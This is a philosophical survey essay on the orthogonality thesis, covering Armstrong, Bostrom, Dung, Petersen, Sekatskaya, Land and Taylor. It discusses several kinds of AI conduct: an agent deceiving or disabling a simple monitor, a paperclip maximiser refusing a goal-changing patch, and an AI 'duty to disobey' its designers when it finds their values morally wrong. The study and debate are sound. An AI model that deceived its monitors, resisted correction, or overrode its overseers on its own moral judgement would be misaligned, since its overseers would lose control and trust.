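Armstrong tries to get from theory to physical possibility with a thought experiment. In it, an AIXI-like super-agent with goal G has to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue G. If it succeeds, such an AI is physically possible, even though the super-agent itself is not. The weak point is whether it would succeed. The super-agent would presumably find the best physical design for G, but a critic could reply that the best design for some goals is not very intelligent.

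Armstrong's list of what a critic would have to believe is more persuasive. The critic must hold that, for at least one goal G, no training process or evolutionary pressure could produce a capable agent that pursues G. The critic must also hold that a human society with a strong desire to build such an agent would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. Because Armstrong counts a society as an agent, the critic must even hold that a rich society highly motivated to achieve G could not achieve it.

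The society counts as an example only under a loose definition of a goal. In a footnote, Armstrong says that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so an agent that always ends up making ice cream has making ice cream as a goal. By this standard, a society that makes paperclips for money has making paperclips as a goal. But its people want the money, and would stop making paperclips if the payments stopped. The example shows that highly capable systems can pursue paperclips, which matters for predicting their behavior, but it doesn't show that they can want paperclips for their own sake.

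### AI that people could build

For human-level AI, Armstrong starts with the variety of human goals, from those of religious saints and serial killers to those of firefighters and conceptual artists. He argues that people could give an AI any goal that some human has had. This is most plausible for a digital copy of a human brain. He also notes that famous scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. Such cases show that great ability does not guarantee good morals in humans, but they are weaker evidence that high intelligence can be joined to very alien goals, because all these people had human brains and upbringings.

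Armstrong suggests several ways to produce stranger goals:

- Designers could use rewards to push a human-like goal to an extreme, or take a copy of a devoted charity worker and replace "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips". He acknowledges that the replacement is speculative.
- They could build an "anti-agent" whose only aim is to frustrate another agent's plans.
- They could introduce random errors into an AI, which would probably make it less capable, and then use evolution to restore its abilities.
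- They could combine a clever program that values its own survival with a simple "gun wielder", which measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the clever part if it does badly.

The gun wielder argument is ingenious because the wielder need not be intelligent. But it works only for goals that a simple device can measure, and the intelligent agent under threat has a reason to deceive or disable the device. Armstrong replies that a human-like agent would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors. It is far from obvious that other kinds of AI would do the same.

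### What follows if superintelligent goals converge

Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable in the case of superintelligence, because the process of making an AI superintelligent might be unable to produce one with certain goals. He calls this "incompleteness" if there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have, and "convergence" if all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals.

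Armstrong's case against convergence is that builders would resist it. People who wanted a superintelligence with goal G would try to stop its goals from drifting, and so would a self-improving AI. Convergence requires nearly all of them to fail, even if they foresee the problem. Armstrong also asks why failed attempts should all lead to the same few goals, when accidents and bugs might just as easily produce many different ones. He admits that these arguments are weaker against incompleteness.

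He then argues that if the thesis were false, nobody could build an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI that wants paperclips could ask an Oracle what would happen if it bought a certain mine or bribed a certain official, then choose whichever action led to the most paperclips. Together, the two systems would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. A believer in convergence could reply that a superintelligence would refuse to help or would mislead the questioner, but this reply requires the substantial claim that people could never build an Oracle. Another objection is that a human-level AI might not think to ask about the best plans, so the combined system could be weaker than a single superintelligence.

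In another of Armstrong's examples, the owners of an AI that loves humanity offer it something very good in return for working on goal G for a day. They then switch it off without delivering the reward and start a fresh copy the next morning. Armstrong argues that if the AI would do the work when its owners intended to keep their promise, the same program with the same inputs would do it when they did not. The logic is sound, but it applies only if the AI accepts the offer, and an AI that loved humanity might refuse many kinds of work or demand proof that its owners were honest. Armstrong acknowledges that this example may feel like a weaker argument.

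These examples count against the idea that superintelligence must lead to particular goals, but much less against the idea that it usually does. As *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* points out, even if Oracles are possible and controls sometimes work, the goals of superintelligent AIs might still be strongly correlated, as human goals are.

### Hume on belief and desire

Bostrom compares the orthogonality thesis with the Humean theory of motivation, which says that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Two people may both believe that it is raining and that an umbrella would keep them dry. One takes the umbrella and the other, who likes getting wet, leaves it at home. Applied to intelligence, the argument runs:

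1. Every action requires a desire as well as beliefs.
2. Beliefs cannot create a new final desire by themselves.
3. Greater intelligence means better beliefs and better reasoning about means.
4. Therefore greater intelligence does not by itself force an agent to adopt a new final goal.

The argument needs the premise that beliefs cannot create desires. Otherwise, an intelligent agent might learn something that gave it a new final desire. Bostrom takes Hume to rule this out by separating belief from motive. Everitt and colleagues read Hume similarly, saying that on his account one can never rationally derive a passion. The premise about intelligence is more or less true by Bostrom's definition, so the controversial part is Hume's psychology.

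Hume also observed that writers on morality slip from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follows from the first. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* treats Bostrom as relying on this gap, but Bostrom's point is about motivation. The gap still supports orthogonality because, as the Arbital article notes, a paperclip maximiser needs to answer only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce, and never whether paperclips are good.

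Philosophers disagree about the Humean theory. Proctor (2010), in *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, rejects it in favour of a broadly Kantian account, on which knowing a moral truth means knowing a reason for action. If such knowledge can motivate, a sufficiently intelligent being might acquire it and act morally. The philosopher John Danaher calls this the motivating belief objection in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's book. He thinks Bostrom was wise not to rely on Hume. Bostrom offers three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

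An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivating belief. Suppose a machine's belief that stealing is wrong counts for 5 points against taking some wire, but the wire would make 1,000 paperclips worth one point each. The machine takes the wire. Proctor's account leaves room for this, since it allows moral reasons to contribute to a decision without settling it. But if the machine could get equally good wire honestly, it would do so, so it cares slightly about something besides paperclips. This argument therefore allows almost any behaviour, but not quite any pure goal. It fails if motivating beliefs always outweigh opposing desires, or if they gradually weaken them.

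Alternatively, an agent might be extremely intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. An anthropologist can predict which foods a religion's followers will refuse without believing that any food is forbidden. Similarly, a superintelligence might know everything people say about right and wrong without holding moral beliefs of its own. This seems possible if such beliefs wouldn't help it predict or plan. If they would help, an agent without them would be at a disadvantage.

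Finally, an intelligent system might be so alien that it has nothing that works like human beliefs and desires, in which case a theory about how beliefs motivate would not apply to it. This argument is the hardest of the three to assess. Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes skill at prediction, and a system that predicts well presumably needs something that keeps track of the world, as a belief does. Even AIXI has its weighted programs for this. Bostrom also adds the condition that designers could make the alien system pursue any given goal, which is a large part of what he needs to show.

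### Who has to prove what

In the 2012 draft of his paper, Armstrong said the paper would succeed if people who expect a smart AI to work out the right morality had to argue for that view instead of assuming it. He wrote that until someone names a goal that no intelligent agent could have, and gives strong reasons why none could have it, "we can assume the Orthogonality statement established in the theoretical case".

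This is fair for logical possibility. The letter-writing planner and AIXI are specific designs that can be given any utility function or reward, so someone who thinks a certain goal is impossible should be able to say where the design fails. It is less fair for physical possibility, because the two sides disagree about whether such a design could be efficient enough to exist. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* adds that the lack of a known law linking intelligence to motives does not show that no such law exists. The law relating gravity to mass would also have seemed wildly improbable long before its discovery.

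Someone who predicts that most superintelligent AIs will have alien goals needs evidence about developers' methods and intentions, just as someone who expects friendly AI does, because both predictions are about what developers will build.

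## Would a superintelligence discover what is right and act on it?

A superintelligence would know far more than people do about almost everything. Anyone who thinks that moral questions have right answers may expect it to find those answers too, notice that turning a town into paperclips is wrong, and stop. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that a better-performing machine will also be a more moral one. An argument for this needs four premises:

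1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. This is moral realism.
2. A superintelligence would come to know these truths.
3. Anyone who knows that an act is right is thereby moved to do it. This is motivational internalism.
4. In a superintelligence, this motive would prevail over all others.

If all four are true, a superintelligence would act well. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung credits a version of this argument to Olle Häggström and rejects it.

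The argument fails if any premise is false. If there are no moral truths, the machine has nothing to discover. If there are some but intelligence does not reveal them, it could stay ignorant. If moral knowledge does not motivate, it could know that its factory is an atrocity and keep it running. And if the motive is weak, it might give up only a few paperclips for moral reasons. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give the whole argument only a 24% chance of succeeding (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The chance that a superintelligence would act well could be higher, since its designers might manage to give it good goals directly.

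Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

### Are there moral truths for a machine to find?

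For decades, the philosopher Peter Singer thought that moral judgements prescribe conduct rather than state facts. His teacher R. M. Hare held that using moral words commits a speaker to the same prescription whoever is affected, so a slave owner who calls slavery right must accept being a slave if the positions were reversed. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), Singer says it bothered him that the slave owner could stop using moral language and talk about self-interest, and Hare's theory could not show that this was irrational.

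Singer now thinks it plausible, though not certain, that a few moral principles are truths of reason, more like mathematical truths than discoveries about the natural world. He takes them from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. One is that no moment of a person's life matters more than another merely because of when it occurs. Another is that one individual's interests matter no more than the similar interests of anyone else. Singer expects that aliens who could reason could see these truths, which suggests that a machine could too.

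An obvious objection is that evolution shaped people's moral convictions to help them reproduce, whether or not the convictions were true. The philosopher Sharon Street has used this to argue against moral realism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, reply that a belief in impartiality can survive the objection. Evolution easily explains why people favour their own children, but it is much harder to explain why anyone would give equal weight to strangers, since this seems to reduce a person's chances of having descendants. Yet thinkers in many cultures have reached something like this principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that people evolved the ability to reason because it solved practical problems, and then used it to discover truths with no survival value, as they have in higher mathematics.

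De Lazari-Radek and Singer also use this reply against rational egoism, the view that each agent has reason to promote only its own good. Sidgwick could not decide between egoism and universal benevolence. An AI that found the two equally reasonable would have no decisive reason to spare anyone else.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, replies that egoism is at least as safe from the evolutionary objection as impartial benevolence is. Natural selection should favour concern for oneself and one's relatives, which fits pure selfishness no better than pure impartiality. He also doubts that thinkers have converged much. Confucian and Christian teachings about helping others depend on roles and reciprocity, and differ greatly from the claim that everyone's happiness counts equally. Crisp now finds impartial benevolence more secure than egoism, on other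 grounds, but he thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when equally able colleagues disagree with them.

*Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) identifies a deeper problem. The principle of impartiality, that everyone's good counts equally, doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. The obvious addition is that suffering is bad, but few beliefs have a simpler evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. So if an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality towards one's family, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. Any defence of that belief may also work for partiality.

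Kahane's argument concerns what people are justified in believing, so it leaves open whether moral truths exist. But it suggests that a machine could discover impartiality and learn very little from it, because the machine would know to weigh everyone's good equally without knowing what that good consists of. It is a separate question whether a machine could learn that pain is bad without feeling any.

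### Missing a truth without being stupid

Defenders of the second premise usually argue that good moral reasoning uses the same abilities as other good reasoning. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that minds may learn to respond to evidence and to moral considerations together, so that removing one ability would damage the other. Railton points to evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, a brilliant but amoral machine is less likely, though not ruled out.

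Dung's own summary of the article mentions more evidence from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and most outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. This evidence is weak because the Nazis drove many of these scientists out for being Jewish, and people don't need unusual moral insight to oppose a government that persecutes them.

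Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is a useful test of the second premise. He violates the first of Sidgwick's principles by treating a moment of suffering as unimportant merely because of the day on which it falls. If Parfit is right that this is irrational, the man fails to appreciate a truth about reasons. But he could plan perfectly, which for Bostrom is enough to make him highly intelligent.

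Bostrom treats moral truths the same way. He grants for the sake of argument that any fully rational agent would understand the moral facts, and that fully understanding them would be enough to make it act on them. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, because an agent might lack some faculty that this understanding requires and still be superb at prediction and planning. He can therefore accept the premises about moral truth and motivation and still reject the one about knowledge. This is enough to defend a claim about what is possible, but it does not show that the missing faculty really is separable from skill at planning, which Railton doubts.

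Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that the man is a worse planner than Bostrom thinks. He uses Street's version of the case, in which the character is called Hortense. To save a little money on anaesthetic, Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to plan ahead to stop herself. She might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but on Tuesday she will know every detail of the plan. Petersen says that Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week, which a competent planner would try to avoid.

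Street defended the preference and imagined a creature for whom it makes sense. Every Tuesday, his psychology changes so that he still feels pain but does not mind it. Petersen agrees that this creature is coherent, but thinks the creature's real goal is to avoid distress every day.

Hortense has difficulties because she wants different things on different days. A paperclip maximiser wants the same thing every day, so it has no reason to work against itself. Even if Petersen is right about Hortense, her case shows only that some odd goals make planning harder, and making paperclips isn't one of them.

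### Knowing what is right and not caring

Dung is willing to suppose that a superintelligence would answer moral questions better than anyone else and write excellent ethics papers. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the machine might know what it ought to do and not care.

Motivational internalism holds that an agent can't sincerely judge that it ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. The view has some intuitive appeal. If a man says he ought to visit a sick friend but has no inclination to go, people will wonder whether he means it.

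The standard counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, such as a hypothetical professor of ethics who publishes good work and gives students wise advice but is completely unmoved by any of it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Externalists, who reject internalism, say that the professor knows what is right but is not motivated to do it. Internalists reply that the professor does not sincerely make moral judgements, and perhaps uses "ought" to mean only "what other people call obligatory".

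Dung argues that internalism would give no protection even if it were true. Suppose a superintelligence declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An externalist would say that it knew killing was wrong and did not care, and an internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it would have killed everyone in either case.

The argument for a moral superintelligence therefore depends on what "know" means. If knowing what is right means being able to answer any moral question correctly, a superintelligence may well know it, but so does the amoral professor, who isn't motivated to act on it. If knowing what is right also requires being motivated to act on it, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would have that knowledge.

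I think a moral realist's best reply is the stronger claim that understanding a moral truth produces a motive, much as following a proof produces a belief. Proctor's Kantian account is close to this.

Dung's reply does not settle that claim, because Dung treats internalism as a view about which states count as moral judgements, not about what causes motives. But a causal claim needs evidence, and this one would have to hold for minds very unlike human ones.

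Many internalists hold weaker views. Some say that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

Müller and Cannon objected that people can reconsider their goals, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung agrees that it probably could, but says it might have no motive to change its goals, since a paperclip maximiser would expect fewer paperclips if it came to care about morality.

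People do change their goals, however, so Dung needs to explain why a machine would be different. Dung suggests that human final goals are really basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. Dung also suggests that current training methods set an AI's goals separately from its abilities. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and the system learns to obtain it, and almost any reward works if the system receives it often enough. Dung leaves open whether this would still be true of a system with the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs.

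### Would the moral motive win?

A person can sincerely judge that an act is right and still not do it because another desire is stronger. Many people believe they should give more to charity and feel some desire to do so, but keep the money. A defender of the fourth premise could say this is a human weakness, caused by temptation or tiredness, and that a perfectly rational machine would do whatever it judged best.

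Singer hopes that aliens clever enough to reach Earth would see that human interests deserve similar weight to their own. But he admits that some might understand the argument and eat people anyway because they like the taste. He says such aliens, like humans, would not be purely rational.

A paperclip maximiser, though, makes paperclips because it wants to after careful thought, not because of a moment of weakness, and skill at planning does not require it to rank morality above paperclips. The fourth premise is more plausible if "rational" means responding correctly to all reasons, including moral ones. But it then applies only to a superintelligence that is rational in this sense, and Bostrom's definition of intelligence does not require that.

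### Petersen's argument from learning

Petersen reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that moral truths exist or that knowing them motivates action. He starts by noting that the instruction "maximise paperclips" is surprisingly vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation. It also leaves open whether something still counts as a paperclip if all the paper, and everyone who might use it, has been turned into paperclips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

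Petersen argues that an agent can learn that a final goal is mistaken by judging it for coherence, meaning how well the agent's beliefs and possible goals fit together. For example, a machine that discovers that a certain material does not exist has to drop the goal of making paperclips from it. Any standard for judging final goals might seem to be the agent's real final goal, but Petersen holds that coherence is too formal to be a goal in its own right, though it is enough to guide reasoning.

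Coherence alone does not make an agent good. Petersen accepts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be perfectly coherent. He therefore adds several steps:

- A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, as Hortense fails to do.
- Software can be copied, split and merged, so a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor that carries on its goals.
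- The same chain runs backwards to the people who designed the machine. It would try to specify its goal in a way that continues theirs, and would conclude that they wanted useful paperclips.
- The designers are connected to other people in the same way, so the machine would end up looking for a coherent set of goals that takes everyone into account. Petersen says this "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

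The backward step is the least convincing. A machine has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will then help achieve them, but it has no similar reason to serve its predecessors, whose work is already done. Many people know that evolution shaped them to reproduce and still use contraception without feeling incoherent. A machine whose goal was still vague might consult its designers' intentions to clarify it, but it could also clarify it in some other consistent way.

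Petersen points out another gap in his argument. Engineers might be able to specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so precisely that the machine would have little left to learn. If such a simple goal were enough to produce a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. That is far too low to rely on, but he thinks it is high enough to affect how much money should go to AI safety instead of to people who are starving today.

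### "Natural alignment" in 2026

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, revives the hope that AI might come to share human morality without being forced to, which she calls natural alignment. In one of the two ways she describes this happening, moral realism is true, and humans and machines might discover the same moral truths, just as they can prove the same theorem. She thinks there is a decent chance of this. But she also argues that recognising an obligation doesn't compel an agent to fulfil it. A free agent can break a moral law, unlike a physical one, so even a machine that knew the moral truth might act badly.

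The other way does not require moral realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both have to swim, and intelligent social beings might likewise arrive at similar rules because they all have to cooperate. Sekatskaya's example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, without which a social species would probably die out. But that rule protects only members of the group, so a society of machines could follow it and still kill people.

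Sekatskaya recognises that a machine might drop its concern for humans once it no longer needed them, since it could rewrite itself much faster than people can change their biology. She compares such a rewrite to taking a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. Someone who cares about babies would refuse the pill, even if they were offered a reward and faced no punishment for taking it. She argues that an AI could likewise refuse to remove its concern for humans if it identified wholeheartedly with its moral values and people recognised it as an agent with rights.

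The thought experiment is a good reason to expect a caring machine to stay caring, but it does not explain why the machine would care to begin with. By the same reasoning, a machine that cares only about paperclips would refuse a pill that would make it love babies.

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes three conditions for an AI to have an ethics of its own rather than rules its designers gave it. The AI must be able to work out moral principles for itself, intend to do what they require, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. An amoralist would meet the first condition but not the second, so by this standard moral reasoning alone does not give an AI its own ethics.

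Lu supports the proposal by comparing two game-playing programs. Observers attributed Deep Blue's victory at chess to brute-force search and human-written rules. AlphaGo, which later beat the best human players at the board game Go, found new strategies that professionals then studied, so it was natural to credit it with insight of its own. Lu suggests that people could one day have similar grounds for crediting an AI with its own morality. But AlphaGo was original in how it won, and its designers had chosen winning as the goal. The comparison makes it easier to imagine a machine that has new moral insights than one that adopts a new final goal because of them.

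### When doing right means disobeying people

A superintelligence that always did what was right might still do things people strongly opposed. Sekatskaya says an AI would have a duty to disobey its designers if it discovered that their values conflicted with the moral truth. Her main example is an AI that saw itself as a moral agent and would therefore reject values that treated it as a mere tool.

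The conflict could be much more serious. In *The logic of effective altruism*, Singer (2015) writes that replacing humans with another form of conscious intelligent life would not in itself be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. He cares whether an AI would promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings, itself included, not whether it would be friendly to humans. A machine with these values that cared only about total happiness would choose to support a hundred billion digital minds over ten billion equally happy people if both required the same resources.

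Dung accepts that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and says that people probably ought not to resist in that case. The machine Petersen describes would be less likely to conclude that extinction is good, because it would build its ethics from existing goals, including the desire of billions of people to stay alive.

People would also have to decide whether to believe a machine that claimed to have found a moral reason for something terrible. It might be right, mistaken or lying, and they would struggle to tell which. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Singer for the Future of Life Institute, asked what explanation from such a "moral oracle" could ever be enough for people to trust it.

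## Do goals stay separate when a mind learns and reflects?

A machine might change its goals without discovering anything about morality. It might drop a goal on reflection, or learn that the goal rests on a false belief about the world. It might also lose to rivals with different goals. If these processes always led intelligent minds to the same few goals, the orthogonality thesis would be hard to defend even if there were no moral truths.

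### Why an agent would protect its goals

Bostrom expects most agents to resist a change of final goal because it would make them less likely to achieve their present one. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would resist switching to thumbtacks. But an intelligent agent routinely revises its subgoals as it learns. For software, Bostrom thinks, keeping the final goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal.

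Suppose a machine that values paperclips has ten days to run, and each day it can either make 1,000 paperclips or print 5,000 stamps. After the first day, it can install a patch that would make it value stamps instead.

| Option | Paperclips made | Stamps printed | Score by present goal | Score by new goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse the patch | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Install the patch | 1,000 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 45,000 |

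The machine refuses because it decides by its present goal, which counts only paperclips and gives stamps no value. It may correctly predict that it would score 45,000 by the new goal, but that gives it no reason to switch. A more intelligent machine would make better predictions and refuse for the same reason.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to examine how agents with randomly selected desires would choose, and finds a bias towards preserving those desires. A bias allows exceptions, and Bostrom lists four:

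- Social signalling: an agent may adopt a final goal, such as keeping its promises, to win others' trust. The paperclip maximiser that Miller and colleagues describe changes its goals for a similar reason.
- Others' preferences: someone else may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may change them to satisfy or frustrate that person.
- Preferences about its own goals: an agent may already want to become, for example, the kind of agent that acts out of compassion.
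- Storage costs: a utility function takes up memory and processing time. Suppose a clause about gold paperclips costs the equivalent of two paperclips to store, and has a one in a thousand chance of making a difference of 500. Keeping it is worth only half a paperclip on average, so the machine does better to delete it.

An agent with no partners or rivals could ignore the first two. An agent saving storage space would drop only the parts of a goal that hardly ever affect what it does, and a preference about one's own goals is itself a goal, which an agent may lack. Except perhaps under intense competition, none of this pushes intelligent agents in general towards any particular goal.

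People seem much more willing to let their goals change. Bostrom suggests that they often don't know exactly what their final goals are, so only their beliefs about those goals change. But sometimes the goals themselves change, as when someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that this person may want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which bring the new goal with them. Both explanations trace the new goal to an old one, which is plausible for a planned child but less so for someone who drifts from one passion to another.

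### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that an agent makes a mistake by abandoning its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. An ends-rational agent could drop a goal it came to think worthless, as Müller and Cannon expect a general intelligence to be able to do. But Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality, which Southan and colleagues say an agent never violates by giving up a goal.

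In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever it is in front of her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. She refused no cake while she had the goal, so she never failed to take the means to a goal she had.

A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies by adapting another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic argues that if she decides not to press it, she makes her mistake on the first day, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knowingly ensures that it won't be.

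Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal, as Marian would by throwing away her paint. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure then comes only after the agent has dropped the goal. The critic answers that agents are means-irrational because they fail to take a necessary step towards a goal, not because they fail to achieve it, and that keeping the goal is a necessary step.

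The critic seems to be right, because Marian's goal, her belief about the button and her decision not to press it all belong to the first day. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, notes that the standard examples of irrationality involve attitudes a person has at the same time, and that it is not obvious whether rationality also makes demands across time. This would help Southan and colleagues if the critic blamed Marian for what she does on the second day.

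The disagreement is partly about what it means to have a goal. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, losing the goal is a bad outcome, because the wall will stay unpainted. If she wants only to avoid having unfulfilled goals, she can drop the goal and save herself the work. Another commenter expresses a similar distinction in mathematical terms. Two agents might try to maximise the expected value of different sums:

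- By the present goal: Σ V₀(sₜ)
- By whatever goal the agent has at the time: Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is the agent's goal now, and Vₜ is its goal at time t. A machine that used the second formula would install the stamp patch, because it would count 1,000 points for paperclips and 45,000 for stamps. It would score even higher by giving itself a trivially easy goal. The commenter finds this kind of agent strange, and expects AI systems to be more like an agent that uses the first formula.

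Southan replies that the argument does not depend on a particular formula, and that an agent, especially one without feelings, could pursue something for its own sake without caring whether it kept that goal. Such an agent may be possible, but it is unclear whether its "goal" is what Bostrom had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* notes that some philosophers think tending to be instrumentally rational is part of what it is to have an intention or a desire.

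Southan also grants that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, which is enough to support many predictions about AI. The dispute matters more for instrumental convergence than for orthogonality, because an agent could rationally keep the goal of making paperclips even if it could also rationally give it up.

### When a goal's concepts do not fit the world

An agent can judge a change by its present goal only if that goal gives meaningful scores to the possible outcomes. New knowledge can make those scores less meaningful.

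Around 1800, many scientists thought that heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones. A machine might have been built then with the goal of storing as much caloric as possible in a sealed tank. If it later studied physics and learned that caloric does not exist, every possible tank would score zero under a literal reading of its goal.

The machine could try to replace caloric with one of two real quantities, energy or entropy. Caloric resembles energy because adding it makes things hotter. It also resembles entropy, which is roughly a measure of how widely energy has spread out. In Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory, caloric passes through an ideal engine without loss, which is true of entropy but not of heat energy. The choice affects what the machine does. Suppose the tank is insulated, with gas in one half, nothing in the other, and a valve between them. Opening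 the valve would increase the entropy but leave the energy almost exactly the same, so the machine has a reason to open the valve only if it has replaced caloric with entropy.

Two such machines could know all of physics and still choose differently. Their intelligence forces them to revise the goal but doesn't obviously determine how. They can't use the old goal to choose a revision, because it gives every tank the same score. Learning can therefore change a goal without leading all intelligent minds to the same one.

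Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might restate its goal when its picture of the world changes. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, describes this as a problem of translation. The agent needs a function f that takes a state of the world as the new theory describes it and gives the matching state in the old theory's terms. It can then keep its old utility function:

U_new(state) = U_old(f(state))

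The difficulty is finding f. Taylor has found no satisfactory general method, but would withdraw the argument if one appeared. Taylor also suggests that caring about paperclips is natural at roughly human intelligence, but less so for minds that understand the world better. This is less convincing, since physicists can still easily recognize a paperclip. A superintelligence could presumably keep using the everyday concept, although it would have to settle some borderline cases.

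### Does intelligence come to value itself?

The British philosopher Nick Land expects intelligent minds to end up with one particular goal. In *Against Orthogonality*, quoted in the blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he rejects the idea that goals come from outside and intelligence only serves them ("values are transcendent in relation to intelligence").

Land starts from the work of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain basic drives, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Bostrom treats these drives as instrumental goals. Land thinks they are the only final goals that matter, because nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one. He considers the drive to become more intelligent the most important. He thinks resisting it is futile, because an AI that constantly improved its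 own intelligence would outcompete one tied to an outside goal. He dismisses the objection that humanity would then be doomed, which he considers an expression of fear rather than an argument. Land is right that a frightening conclusion can still be true.

But means can turn into ends in many ways. A taste for sugar probably evolved because sugar provides energy, but people now enjoy sweetness for its own sake. The same may be true of curiosity, friendship and status. If final goals arise this way, the process has so far produced a great variety of them, and love of intelligence is only a small part of that variety.

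Land also needs to explain why a paperclip maximiser would stop caring about paperclips. It would want more intelligence only to make more paperclips, and it would refuse to start valuing intelligence for its own sake for the same reason that the machine above rejected stamps. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which defends a version of Land's view, denies that a "dumb target" would remain stable under open-ended reflection. That is possible, but a mind needs some standard to judge its target dumb, and the maximiser judges by the number of paperclips.

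Competition could shape an agent's goals even if reflection does not. It would favour agents that improve their intelligence when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but such agents need not value intelligence for its own sake. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An AI that can get reliable advice from others might likewise have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom does expect intelligence to be extremely valuable to an agent that has open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. But once that agent had no serious rivals, competition would no longer shape its goals.

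If Land means that no superintelligence could have any other final goal, he is denying that a paperclip maximiser is logically possible. His argument from competition supports only a weaker claim about likelihood, the top rung of the ladder of claims about orthogonality. If wanting paperclips is a competitive handicap, the argument may also count against the claim of no extra difficulty. But a paperclip maximiser remains logically possible, because showing that it would lose a competition does not show that it could not exist.

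### Goals that change without converging

Land inspired much of Taylor's obliqueness thesis, but Taylor does not think that all goals converge. The thesis holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without leading every agent to the same ones. Taylor compares the relationship between intelligence and goals to an angle, which would be 90 degrees if the two were completely independent and zero if all goals converged. Taylor's rough guess is three degrees, but Taylor admits that it is unclear what this number measures.

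The main target is Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, that a strange goal adds no extra difficulty. Taylor interprets it partly as a claim about the length of computer programs:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant

This would be wrong if some goals could reuse parts of the mind that pursues them. For example, a mind that understands the world using certain mathematical structures would need less extra code for a goal defined with those structures. Some combinations of mind and goal would then be simpler than others, and perhaps more common. The argument is reasonable, but the effect may be small, because a thousand extra lines of code to define a paperclip would hardly matter in a program with billions of lines.

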